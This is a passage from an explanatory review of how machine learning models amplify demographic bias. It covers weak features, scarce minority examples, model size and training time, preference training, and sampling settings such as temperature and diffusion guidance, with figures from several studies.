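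Each weak feature's excess weight is small, but the excesses add up because they nearly all favor class 1. Suppose 200 weak features should each have a weight of 0.01 but get 0.03. An example with all of them receives 6 points towards class 1 instead of 2. Few weak features favor class 0, so little offsets this excess. Some class 0 examples will have many of the class 1 features by chance, and the model puts them in class 1.

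The bias grew with the number of weak features and shrank as the training data increased. A support vector machine, another simple kind of model, showed the same bias when trained with gradient descent but very little when trained with a different method. This is good evidence that gradient descent contributes to the bias, at least in data like these.

The remedy is to remove the weak features. Leino and colleagues ranked features by their influence on the model's output, kept those with the most influence in each direction and dropped the others. They chose how many to keep by looking for the lowest bias that did not reduce accuracy on the training data. These are some of the results on new data:

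| Dataset | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 7.7 | 0.2 | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Prostate | 47.3 | 10.0 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| Smokers | 47.4 | 8.0 | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| Colon | 23.1 | 22.6 | 58.5% | 58.7% |
| PC/Mac | 1.6 | 1.4 | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| Artificial data | 24.1 | 23.6 | 74.9% | 74.8% |

On most datasets the remedy didn't reduce accuracy, and on a few it made the model much more accurate. Oddly, it barely reduced the bias on the artificial data, which Leino and colleagues had designed to show the problem. A standard method that penalises large weights cut the bias there to 5.7 points, but accuracy fell to 71.4%. The CelebA result is also hard to explain, because the neural network's features were split almost evenly between the two classes, so a surplus on one side can hardly have caused the bias. The remedy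 clearly works on some real data, but perhaps not always for the reason that inspired it.

Whether weak features widen a gap between groups of people depends on which group has them more often. A hiring model that gave too much weight to dozens of minor signs of a long career would favour whichever group had longer careers. This is an extrapolation, since Leino and colleagues did not compare groups of people.

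### Too few examples of a group

A model mostly learns the patterns of the larger group, because the smaller group's errors add little to the average loss. Wang and colleagues argue that a model scoring the California science test may treat fluent students' phrasing as a sign of a good answer if it has seen hardly any top-mark answers from English language learners. It would then mark down learners who make the same scientific point in different words.

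For this to happen, the groups must write differently. Wang and colleagues compared answers that had received the same mark and found that a simple classifier, given one answer from each group, would pick out the learner's about four times in five. They attribute the difference to style, but some of it could be scientific content, since the marking scale had only three levels and answers of somewhat different quality could share a mark.

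Each of the study's five questions had about 200,000 answers, roughly 30,000 of them from learners. Wang and colleagues set aside 30% of the answers for tuning and testing, then trained on only 1% of the rest to imitate the shortage of data in smaller tests. Each training sample therefore contained between 5 and 26 top-mark answers from learners. They adapted BERT, an early language model, to give marks of 0, 1 or 2.

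Two kinds of error make up the growth in the gap between the groups' rates of top marks:

$$\text{Growth} = \big(\text{FP}_{\text{other}} - \text{FP}_{\text{learner}}\big) + \big(\text{FN}_{\text{learner}} - \text{FN}_{\text{other}}\big)$$

FP is the share of a group's answers that wrongly get the top mark, and FN is the share that wrongly miss it. If the model treats fluent phrasing as good science, both brackets should be positive, because other students would get more undeserved top marks and learners would miss more of the top marks they had earned. The gap widened on all five questions, and chance is unlikely to explain any of these results. But Wang and colleagues report only the total growth, so their results fit the explanation without showing that both kinds of error contributed.

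The natural remedy is to add examples of the kind that are missing. Wang and colleagues tried adding twenty top-mark answers from learners in four different ways. The table gives the average growth in the gap, in percentage points:

| Question | Nothing added | Real answers | Copies | Paraphrases | Synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
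| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 |

Copies help test whether low weight explains the amplification, because repeating an answer increases its weight in the average loss but adds no new wording. If low weight were the whole problem, copies should have worked about as well as real answers. They did on questions 3 and 5, but on question 1 real answers removed most of the amplification and copies removed none. Training may therefore need to include more of the different ways learners write good answers, as well as give those answers more weight. This interpretation is tentative because the results vary so much between training runs.

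The synthetic answers come from BRIDGE, the method Wang and colleagues propose. The large language model GPT-4o rewrites the scientific content of a fluent student's top-mark answer in the style of a real answer by a learner. Another model then discards the rewrites that don't look like a student's work. The synthetic answers beat or nearly matched the real ones on every question, though neither helped on question 4. The method depends on separating what students know from how they write, which would be difficult in a test of writing. It also automatically gives every surviving rewrite the top mark, so a rewrite that garbled the science would train the grading model to reward a bad answer.

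With the synthetic answers, overall accuracy changed by only −0.10 to +0.21 percentage points, depending on the question. This is weak reassurance, because top-mark answers from learners are so rare that the model could mark every one of them wrongly and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

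## How do model size and training time change the amplification?

Developers often have to use the data available, but they can choose how large a model to train and for how long. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) reports the first controlled experiments on how these choices affect amplification. The experiments used the directional measure, which compares each group's rate of positive predictions with its rate of positive labels.

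### Experiments with inverted images

In real photographs, women and men differ in clothes, settings and much else, so it is hard to vary how strongly gender correlates with a label while keeping everything else the same. Hall and colleagues therefore created two artificial groups by inverting some of the pictures in standard collections of small images, as in a photographic negative, and leaving the rest unaltered. To get a yes-or-no task, they labeled a random half of each collection's categories positive, and they averaged results over 20 such random choices. The groups were easy to tell apart, and a network trained to detect inversion was right about every picture in Fashion MNIST (clothes) and about 96% of those in CIFAR-100 (animals, plants and objects).

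Hall and colleagues controlled the bias with a setting called ε, inverting each positive picture with probability ½ − ε and each negative picture with probability ½ + ε. Inversion carries no information about the label at ε = 0 and predicts it perfectly at ε = ½. At ε = 0.3, 80% of the unaltered pictures are positive, compared with 20% of the inverted ones. A model that ignored the objects and labeled every unaltered picture positive and every inverted picture negative would be right 80% of the time. It would score 0.20 on the directional measure, the maximum at that setting. In general, the maximum is ½ − ε.

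On Fashion MNIST, the networks did not amplify the bias at ε = 0, where there was no bias to amplify, or at ε = ½, where it could not increase further. They amplified it at every setting in between. Amplification generally increased with the bias until the data were almost completely biased, even though the maximum possible amplification falls as ε rises. On CIFAR-100, amplification peaked at a lower ε, and the score was negative at ε = ½. Hall and colleagues suspect that the network sometimes failed to detect that a picture was inverted, and that these mistakes pulled the two groups' rates together.

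They then varied the networks' capacity, meaning how complicated a rule a network can fit. They set the number of layers between 8 and 110, the width of the first layer between 4 and 64 channels, and the weight decay between 0.00001 and 0.01. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so more of it makes the model simpler. In all three cases, amplification was lowest at a medium capacity and rose as capacity increased or decreased from there.

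Hall and colleagues think the two arms of the V have different causes. A small network cannot recognise the objects well, so it relies on inversion instead. A large network can recognise both the objects and the inversion, and it uses inversion to make its predictions more confident, which lowers the training loss. If that is right, the large networks that amplify most should also be overconfident. For example, when they give 90% probabilities, they should be right less than 90% of the time. The evidence is mixed. Among the larger networks, overconfidence and amplification did rise together. Among the smaller ones, amplification fell as overconfidence rose. Cutting the training data made networks steadily more overconfident, but amplification first rose and then fell. Overconfidence may contribute to amplification in large networks, but it can't be the whole cause.

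To test the effect of training set size, Hall and colleagues trained networks on between 10% and 100% of the CIFAR-100 training pictures, with more passes through the smaller samples so that every network got the same number of updates. Accuracy rose steadily with more data, but amplification was highest at an intermediate size. It was lower beyond that size, where extra pictures helped the network recognise the objects. With very few pictures, they suspect, the network learned chance patterns in its sample and missed the real link between inversion and the label. These results don't justify using less data, because the networks trained on very few pictures were also the least accurate.

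The most accurate network amplified bias more than some less accurate networks did. Accuracy kept improving with depth and width over the whole range, even at sizes where amplification was rising again. Accuracy was highest with a weight decay of 0.00019, while amplification was lowest with a weight decay nearly three times as large, 0.00052. A developer who tunes only for accuracy would therefore accept some avoidable amplification.

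*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect such a conflict. It proves that regularised linear regression has a trade-off between error on new data and reliance on a spurious feature, meaning one that is correlated with the label but does not cause it. Some reliance can improve accuracy as long as the new data resemble the training data. At ε = 0.3, for example, inversion helps predict the label of a picture that the network cannot recognise.

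### Whatever is easiest to recognise comes first

Hall and colleagues also followed 50 networks through training on CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.3. Amplification was strongest at the start and declined as accuracy rose. But it rose slightly each time they reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, including near the end of training.

The networks very quickly became accurate on unaltered positives and inverted negatives, the pictures that the lazy rule classifies correctly. They were very inaccurate at first on inverted positives and unaltered negatives, and improved only gradually. So they began with something close to the lazy rule and learned to recognise the objects later.

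A simplified calculation shows why amplification falls as a network recognises more objects. Suppose a network recognises the object in 70% of pictures and labels the other 30% by inversion alone, calling unaltered pictures positive and inverted ones negative. It will label 0.7 × 80% + 30% = 86% of the unaltered pictures positive, when the true figure is 80%. By symmetry, it will label 14% of the inverted pictures positive, when the true figure is 20%, so the directional score is 0.06. If the network learns to recognise 90% of the objects, the score drops to 0.02. The amplification in this example comes only from pictures that the network can't recognise but must still label.

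To test the explanation, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the network had to say whether a picture was inverted and the kind of object determined the group. Early in training, the network dampened the bias instead of amplifying it, and the dampening largely disappeared later. Dampening is expected if the network ignores the group and makes some mistakes, because those mistakes push both groups' positive rates towards a half. For example, if 80% of a group is positive and the network gets 10% of positives and 10% of negatives wrong, it labels 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the group positive.

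The swap changes the whole task at once, so Hall and colleagues also ran a test in which they could adjust the difficulty gradually. They overlaid two pictures from CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories:

$$I = \eta\, I_{\text{group}} + (1-\eta)\, I_{\text{class}}$$

The class picture, which might show an aeroplane, decides the label, while the group picture behind it might show a bird. Raising η from 0 to 1 takes the image from showing only the class picture to showing only the group picture. As before, ε separately controls how often each group goes with each label. The networks dampened the bias when the group picture was faint. The score rose steadily once the group picture was the more visible of the two (η above 0.5), and it became positive at higher values of η. This is good evidence that relative difficulty matters and that the earlier results were not specific to inverted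 pictures.

Other research on how networks learn makes the finding more plausible. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which networks learned simple statistics, such as the difference between the averages of two classes, before subtler patterns. Such networks would learn simple, obvious differences between groups early in training.

Developers can't do much with this directly, because they don't choose how recognisable a group is. They may not want to measure it, since that can mean building a model that predicts people's sex or race. The experiments covered only image recognition with two classes and two groups, and none of the groups were people. Biderman and colleagues stress that the results come from classifiers in controlled settings, and that no theory yet predicts a model's bias from its training data.

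### A theory of shared and separate models

Subramonian and colleagues derived formulas for amplification in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. They use the shared-to-separate ratio, which counts a model as amplifying bias if training it on everyone produces a wider error gap than training one model per group.

Their model is ridge regression with random projections. Ridge regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, with a penalty on large weights. The random projection first replaces the $d$ original features with $m$ random mixtures of them. The model then has one adjustable weight for each mixture, so $m$ is the size of the model. If $z_i$ is the list of mixtures for example $i$, and $\eta$ now stands for the list of weights, training minimises

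$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i\cdot\eta - y_i)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\eta\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This amounts to a very simplified neural network whose first layer is random and stays fixed. Two quantities do most of the work in the theory:

$$\phi = \frac{d}{n}\ \text{(features per sample)}, \qquad \psi = \frac{m}{n}\ \text{(parameters per sample)}$$

For instance, with 400 examples, 300 features and 800 weights, φ is 0.75 and ψ is 2. A model is overparameterised when ψ is above 1, meaning it has more parameters than examples.

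The theory predicts amplification even when the two groups are equally large and the data contain no spurious correlations, as long as the features vary more in one group and the groups follow somewhat different rules. If there are more features than examples, the ratio settles above 1 as the model grows. If there are about as many features as examples, the ratio climbs far above 1 and stays there. Subramonian and colleagues checked the formulas by fitting models to artificial data with 400 examples, and the results matched closely, although the estimates were noisy where errors were large. Bell and Sagun had already found amplification on balanced face photographs, and the theory gives at least one way this can happen.

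Some of the predicted highs and lows occur because a model with just enough parameters to fit every training example tends to do very badly on new data, while a larger model does better again. Suppose there are 400 examples, split equally between two groups, and more than 400 features. Each separate model reaches this point at 200 parameters, but the shared model reaches it at 400. At 200 parameters, the gap between the separate models rises sharply, so the shared model seems to dampen bias. At 400, the shared model's own gap rises sharply, so it seems to amplify bias strongly. A developer who tested only one model size could therefore get a misleading result.

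The theory also explains why uneven label noise shrank the disparity on Colored MNIST, the randomly coloured digits on which a shared model had nearly equal error for red and green. In the formulas, part of a separate model's error is proportional to the label noise in its own group, which was 5% for red and 25% for green. That part is about 0.025V for red and 0.125V for green, where V depends on the features and is the same for both colours, so the separate models' errors differ by about 0.1V. The shared model trains on all the labels, and since red and green digits have the same shapes, the noise harms its predictions for both colours about equally. Its error gap and the ratio are therefore both close to zero.

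Noise does not always help in this way. Subramonian and colleagues also work out a case in which the information about group 1 is concentrated in fewer features, which makes that group easier to learn. If $c$ is the noise in group 2's labels divided by the noise in group 1's, then under some further assumptions the ratio is roughly

$$\frac{c}{|c-1|}$$

When group 1 has five times as much noise, the ratio is 0.25, so sharing a model shrinks the gap. When group 2 has five times as much, the ratio is 1.25. When the noise is nearly equal ($c = 1.1$), the ratio is 11, mainly because the gap between the separate models is so small.

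The theory assumes roughly bell-shaped data and a linear model, so it is still far from describing modern neural networks. Earlier work had shown that models with random features often can't learn even a single unit of the kind most networks contain. In another test on Colored MNIST, with equal noise for both colours, a larger network had a smaller shared gap, as the theory predicts. But the gap between the separate models did not shrink towards zero, though it should have if the two colours were otherwise alike.

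### Where the theory and the experiments disagree

Subramonian and colleagues treat training time as a form of regularisation by setting λ = 1/t, so longer training acts like a weaker penalty. This is an approximation, but other researchers have shown that in linear models the errors differ by a factor of at most 1.69. The theory predicts a ratio of about 1, or no amplification, after a short training run. With more training, the ratio rises and then levels off in overparameterised models, and falls and then levels off in models with fewer parameters than examples. When the number of parameters is close to the number of examples, the ratio falls below 1 and then rises above it.

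Hall and colleagues, by contrast, found the most amplification at the start of training. The two results are compatible because they describe different quantities. At ε = 0.3, the rule that uses only inversion has the highest possible directional score, 0.20, but it misclassifies exactly 20% of each group, so there is no error gap. Separate models that always predicted each group's more common label would also be wrong 20% of the time, and the ratio would be zero divided by zero. A developer who monitored only the error gap would miss the amplification that Hall and colleagues found.

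The same difference probably explains much of the disagreement about small models. Hall and colleagues' smallest networks amplified the bias because they relied on inversion. Small models in the theory tend to dampen the bias, but the theory has no equivalent of inversion in the balanced case, and its models predict numbers instead of choosing between yes and no.

The theory and the experiments mostly agree on large models. Hall and colleagues found that amplification rose again at high capacity, and slightly at the end of training, which fits the theory's prediction for overparameterised models. Their result for training set size may fit too. In the theory, large models amplify bias most when the number of examples is close to the number of features, and less when there are far more or far fewer examples. The experimental curve has the same shape, but this could be a coincidence because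 the measures differ.

### Large models and small groups

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) is a well-known warning about large models. It divided the data into four groups by label and a spurious attribute, then measured the error in the worst-performing group, not amplification. In CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the label was blonde or not blonde and the attribute was male or female. Blonde men were the smallest group. In Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, the label was waterbird or landbird and the attribute was a water or land background.

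Sagawa and colleagues trained the networks with reweighting, which gives every group the same total weight in the loss. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group. This error rose as the networks grew, exceeding 60% for networks large enough to fit every training example. On Waterbirds, worst-group error rose from 26.6% for a small model to at least 42.4% for models that fit every training example. Average error fell as size increased on both datasets.

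Sagawa and colleagues explain this through memorisation. A large model can fit all its training examples in many ways, and the training method seems to favour whichever way requires memorising the fewest. In their artificial dataset, the spurious feature indicated the wrong label in 300 of the 3,000 examples, so a model relying on it has to memorise about 300. The feature that truly determines the label was noisier and, by a rough count from their settings, indicated the wrong label in about 480. Relying on the spurious feature therefore requires less memorisation, but the model then gets new members of the minority wrong. Two results support this explanation. Larger models stopped harming the worst group when Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal in size, and also when they replaced the spurious feature with noise. They also proved a version of the explanation for a linear model, but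 only for extreme data in which the majority makes up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples.

Reweighting fails in large models because multiplying an error by a bigger number has no effect once the error is zero. Discarding examples from the larger groups until all the groups were the same size worked much better. On CelebA, a large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, about the same average as the small reweighted network. A large network trained in the ordinary way on all the data had an average error of 4.6%, so the improvement for blonde men came with many more mistakes overall.

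These findings do not show that making a model larger is harmful under ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues found that, without reweighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group, with errors above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested ordinary training on more kinds of network and found that larger ones did no worse on the worst group and sometimes did better. The improvement was most consistent for pretrained networks, which have already learned from another large dataset. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Perhaps a network that can already recognise birds relies less on the background, which would fit Hall and colleagues' finding about relative difficulty.

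Waterbirds may be too easy a test, though. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) found that many mitigation methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, but that this was harder on six datasets with real demographic groups. Across these six, the number of layers had a weak or inconsistent effect on gaps between groups. The choice of optimiser (the version of gradient descent used) mattered more, but none was best on every dataset. On a CelebA task, the accuracy gap between women and men was 6.8 percentage points with SGD and 7.9 with Adam. On UTKFace, another collection of face photographs, the gap between racial groups was 3.3 points with SGD and 2.3 with Adam.

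Making models much larger did not reliably help either. Tan and colleagues asked models that process both images and text to classify the pictures. Averaged over the datasets, the accuracy gap for the LLaVA models grew from 3.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 7.3 at 34 billion. For Gemma 3, it fell from 10.5 points at 4 billion parameters to 2.1 at 12 billion, then rose to 3.2 at 27 billion. These gaps aren't compared with the training data, so they can't show how much of the disparity the models added.

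### Regularisation and early stopping as remedies

Hall and colleagues recommend choosing a model's size, weight decay and training time partly by how much it amplifies bias, just as developers already choose them for accuracy. This requires knowing which group each person in the test data belongs to. Using the shared-to-separate ratio also takes a lot of computation, because every setting needs a separate model for each group as well as the shared one. Subramonian and colleagues suggest using their theory to narrow the search. For example, if the ratio only rises or only falls as the penalty increases, the best setting for bias is at one end of the range. Developers still have to weigh bias against accuracy.

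A stronger penalty alone is not a dependable remedy. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, it greatly reduced the worst-group error of large reweighted models but raised their average error. Worst-group error fell because the models could no longer fit every example, so the example weights mattered again. Without reweighting, the same penalty did not improve worst-group error. Tan and colleagues found only weak or inconsistent effects of weight decay on real photographs, so the clear V that Hall and colleagues found may not carry over to messier data.

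Early stopping, or ending training before the model has fully fitted its data, can help or harm. The theory predicts that it helps overparameterised models. But in Hall and colleagues' main experiment, stopping very early would have been the worst choice, because the networks were still relying on inversion at that point. The safest course is to save copies of the model throughout training and compare them.

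In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tracked gender bias in Pythia-6.9b, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies from many stages of training. They gave each copy sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun, then asked for the gender of one of the people, with "male", "female" and "not specified" as the possible answers. They measured how far the model's probabilities were from the right answer when that was "male" and when it was "female". These two errors diverged after about 80,000 training steps, as the model became better at answering "male". Stopping training at that point would have reduced the difference from 0.73 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy by 1.7% on LAMBADA, a standard test of predicting a missing word.

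That is a large gain for a small sacrifice, but the measure doesn't show that the model had been amplifying anything in its training text. It would also register a general preference for the word "male", whatever the occupation. Patel and colleagues describe early stopping as a workaround for bias, not a true cure. They tested only for gender bias and warn that stopping at the same point might have unintended effects on other kinds of bias.

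## Do models that generate text and images amplify bias?

Models that generate text and images can amplify bias, although training itself may add less than many published comparisons suggest. A disparity can grow at several stages. Developers first train the model on a huge collection of text or captioned images (pretraining). They often train it further on a smaller, more specialised collection (fine-tuning) and then adjust it towards the answers people prefer (preference training). Whenever someone uses the model, a sampling procedure turns its probabilities into words or pixels.

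### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model learns to predict the next word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that really came next. Suppose 60% of sentences about a cook continue with "she" and 40% with "he". If the model gives "she" a probability of $q$, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it is about 0.67. A model that exaggerated the link by giving "she" a probability of 90% would have a loss of about 0.98. Pretraining therefore penalises exaggeration, unlike training a rule that has to answer yes or no. A generator that fitted its data perfectly and sampled each word from its predicted probabilities would copy the 60/40 split.

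However, real models don't fit their data perfectly. Biderman and colleagues describe a developer who wants an image model's pictures of each occupation to include the same share of women as the real workforce. Matching that share in the training data isn't enough, and no known training method reliably produces the chosen share. They also cite evidence that biases from pretraining persist through fine-tuning.

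Fine-tuning can add to a model's biases. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 biographies written by people. The biographies were divided equally among 28 occupations but not balanced by gender within each one, so they still linked gender with occupation. For each test biography, the model had to choose between the right occupation and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. The researchers measured the gap in accuracy between women and men in each occupation, then combined the 28 gaps using the root mean square, a kind of average that gives large gaps extra weight. This average rose from 10.3 percentage points before fine-tuning to 13.2 after. The result shows that the model's errors became more unequal, but not that the model exaggerated the links in the biographies.

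### Preference training

In preference training, people or other models compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind these raters favour, partly to stop it from producing prejudiced text. Biderman and colleagues point out that this training can reduce bias but can also introduce the biases of the human raters.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that it can do both at once, depending on how one asks. They compared Meta's language model Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, which here means all training after pretraining. Some of their 9,232 prompts asked directly how far the model agreed that "black" goes with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet". Others asked it to pair the words itself. They adapted this method from *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues,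 2025).

When models were asked directly, alignment cut their agreement with the stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%. In the pairing task, however, the share of answers that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, compared with the 50% expected from random pairing.

Sun and colleagues think the aligned model reads "black" and "white" as colours when the context is ambiguous, so it doesn't apply what it learned about avoiding racism. Several results fit this explanation. Adding a word that made the prompt explicitly about colour left the share of biased responses almost unchanged, at 93.6%. Using names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white" lowered it to 38.5%, below the 50% expected by chance.

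The researchers then examined a smaller version, Llama 3 8B, by copying its internal activity for "black" and "white" into a new prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Activity from the aligned model shifted the answer towards colour, almost exactly as prompts openly about colour did. With activity from the unaligned model, the two readings were about equally likely.

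The researchers also tried to make the aligned model more aware of race. Inserting activations from a prompt that was clearly about race lowered the share of biased responses in the pairing task from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms lowered it to 42.4%. The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret because the sample training answer also mentions unequal treatment at work, so the model could have learned to be careful about discrimination in general as well as to read "black" as a race.

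This is reasonable evidence that how the model interprets the words matters, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The small model the researchers examined still gave biased answers to 61.1% of direct questions, so it did not show the large model's contrast between direct and indirect prompts. The models also always gave their most likely answer, which can make a small shift in the probabilities look like a large one.

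The most important objection to the pairing task is that if the model reads "black" as a colour, pairing it with "guilty" may reflect old colour symbolism rather than racial bias. Sun and colleagues count any pairing that a reader could plausibly take as racial. That standard is defensible for text that people will read, but the pairings are weak evidence of how the model would treat a job applicant, especially since the bias disappeared when the prompts used names.

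Evidence from dialect is closer to such decisions. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, describe experiments in which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. Several models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English lower-status jobs, convict them and sentence them to death. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say that alignment reduces open bias but leaves this kind of hidden bias in place, whereas Sun and colleagues found that alignment increased hidden bias. Both findings suggest that developers should not treat a good score on direct questions as evidence that the bias has gone.

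### Temperature

Sampling can amplify a disparity even if the model's probabilities match its training data exactly. Most language models have a setting called temperature, which changes the probabilities before the model draws each word:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's original probability for word $i$, and $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$, the probabilities stay the same. At $T = 0.5$, the exponent is 2, so the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If "she" starts at 60% and "he" at 40%, the squares are 0.36 and 0.16, and the probability of "she" rises to 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 69% without any change to the model.

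| Original split | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 55/45 | 60/40 | 69/31 | 100/0 |
| 90/10 | 75/25 | 90/10 | 99/1 | 100/0 |

Low temperatures make text more predictable, which is often what a user wants. At a temperature close to zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so a thousand stories about a cook would all be about women. A temperature above 1 narrows the gap between women and men, but it also makes mistakes and nonsense more likely because the formula applies to every word in the same way.

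### Samplers for images

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture appears. A setting called guidance controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. At each step, the model works out how to change the picture twice, once with the prompt $y$ and once without it. If $s(x,y)$ and $s(x)$ are these two directions of change for a picture $x$, the sampler follows

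$$\tilde{s} = s(x,y) + w\,[\,s(x,y) - s(x)\,]$$

where $w$ is the guidance scale. A larger $w$ exaggerates whatever distinguishes pictures that fit the prompt from pictures in general.

A rough calculation shows how guidance could affect gender. Suppose it reweighted finished pictures so that a picture's probability became proportional to $p(x \mid y)^{1+w} / p(x)^w$, which real samplers only approximate. If 60% of the model's lawyers are men and half of the people it draws without a prompt are men, then with $w = 1$ the ratio of men to women among lawyers becomes 0.36/0.5 to 0.16/0.5, again about 69/31. If 60% of the people drawn without a prompt are also men, the split stays at 60/40. Guidance exaggerates how much the prompt changes the share of men, whereas a low temperature exaggerates any majority.

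*How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) found that the same trained model could reduce or amplify bias, depending on generation settings such as guidance and the number of steps. The training pictures were handwritten digits, in which each digit usually had its own background colour, and photographs of faces, in which most young people were women and most old people were men. The generated pictures followed these patterns less often than the training pictures did when guidance was low and steps were few, and more often when guidance was high.

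The number of steps also mattered in Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used image generator. When Roos and colleagues asked for "a portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and generally rose with the number of steps. Women's share fell by about three-quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. A score for picture quality stopped improving early, while the share of men kept rising, so a developer might be able to use fewer steps and get slightly less biased pictures of about the same quality, though nearly all of them would still show men.

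Roos and colleagues suspect that taking few steps causes small early errors, which push some pictures away from the most common type. Adding fresh noise during sampling instead strengthened the bias. They suggest this happens because a picture knocked off course usually lands on the more common type, since there are more ways to get there. They have not tested either explanation directly.

These results make it harder to say how biased a model is. Roos and colleagues argue that a very large number of steps comes closest to what the model learned. But users see pictures made with an application's own settings, so an audit of the application should use those settings too.

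### The dispute over the baseline

A study that compares generated pictures with the real workforce answers a different question from one that compares them with the training data. The gap from the workforce has two parts:

$$\text{pictures} - \text{workforce} = (\text{pictures} - \text{training data}) + (\text{training data} - \text{workforce})$$

Suppose women are 48% of scientists, 20% of the scientists in a model's training images and 10% of the scientists in the images it generates. The generated images underrepresent women by 38 percentage points, of which 28 come from the training data and only 10 from the model. If 25% of the scientists in the generated images were women, those images would be less biased than the training data but would still underrepresent women by 23 points.

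Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, made 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion and compared them with US labour statistics. The table shows the share of women in the pictures minus their share in the workforce, in percentage points:

| Version | All 20 occupations | Ten occupations associated with women |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −27.1 | −41.1 |
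| 2.1 | −27.6 | −39.8 |
| XL | −31.2 | −45.9 |
| 3 Medium | −20.4 | −26.0 |

Gupta and Brown call these "amplification gaps", but they did not examine the training data. The figures in the right-hand column also look more like a general tendency to draw men, whatever the job, than like exaggerated stereotypes. Women are 82% of US social workers, so a model that exaggerated the link would draw women more than 82% of the time, but version 2.1 drew them only 22% of the time.

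The shortfall for a single job also depends on how one matches the prompt to the statistics. "Scientist" covers both physicists, about 20% of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75% of whom are. Gupta and Brown used software to label gender and checked only 50 pictures by hand, but its labels matched the reviewer's on 48 of them, so labeling errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large. They also generated every picture with the same guidance setting and number of steps, so the results may not hold for other settings.

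By contrast, *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) found no increase in gender bias over German labour statistics in five image generators, tested with English and German prompts for 151 occupations. In technical and engineering jobs, four of the five models drew a smaller share of men than the statistics show. The five included Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which Gupta and Brown had found to be 20.4 points short of the US workforce.

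The two findings are compatible because Klassert and colleagues compared whole sectors rather than single occupations. If a health sector had equal numbers of nurses, 85% of them women, and surgeons, 25% of them women, then women would make up 55% of the sector. A model that draws 100% of nurses and 10% of surgeons as women would also produce 55% women overall, even though it exaggerates both stereotypes. The German sectors also matched the 151 occupations only roughly.

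German job titles have masculine and feminine forms, and the prompts included some of the feminine ones, such as "Buchhalterin" for a female accountant. Those prompts specify a woman, so they raise women's share of any total that includes them. When the prompts used the masculine form, more than 80% of the faces Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated were male.

Some audits have no figures for either the workforce or the training data. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked two commercial generators for 3,200 pictures of "a person", "someone" and similar subjects. More than 96% of the people each generator drew looked white, but Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew mostly women and GPT Image 1.5 mostly men. These are strong defaults, but the companies' training data are not public, so the results cannot show whether training amplified any bias.

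The workforce can still be a valid comparison for generated pictures. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, distinguish studies that aim for equal numbers of each group from studies that aim for real-world shares. Either can be a sensible goal for a picture library. But a developer deciding whether to fix the data or the training needs to compare the generated pictures with the training data.

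### Captions that don't match prompts

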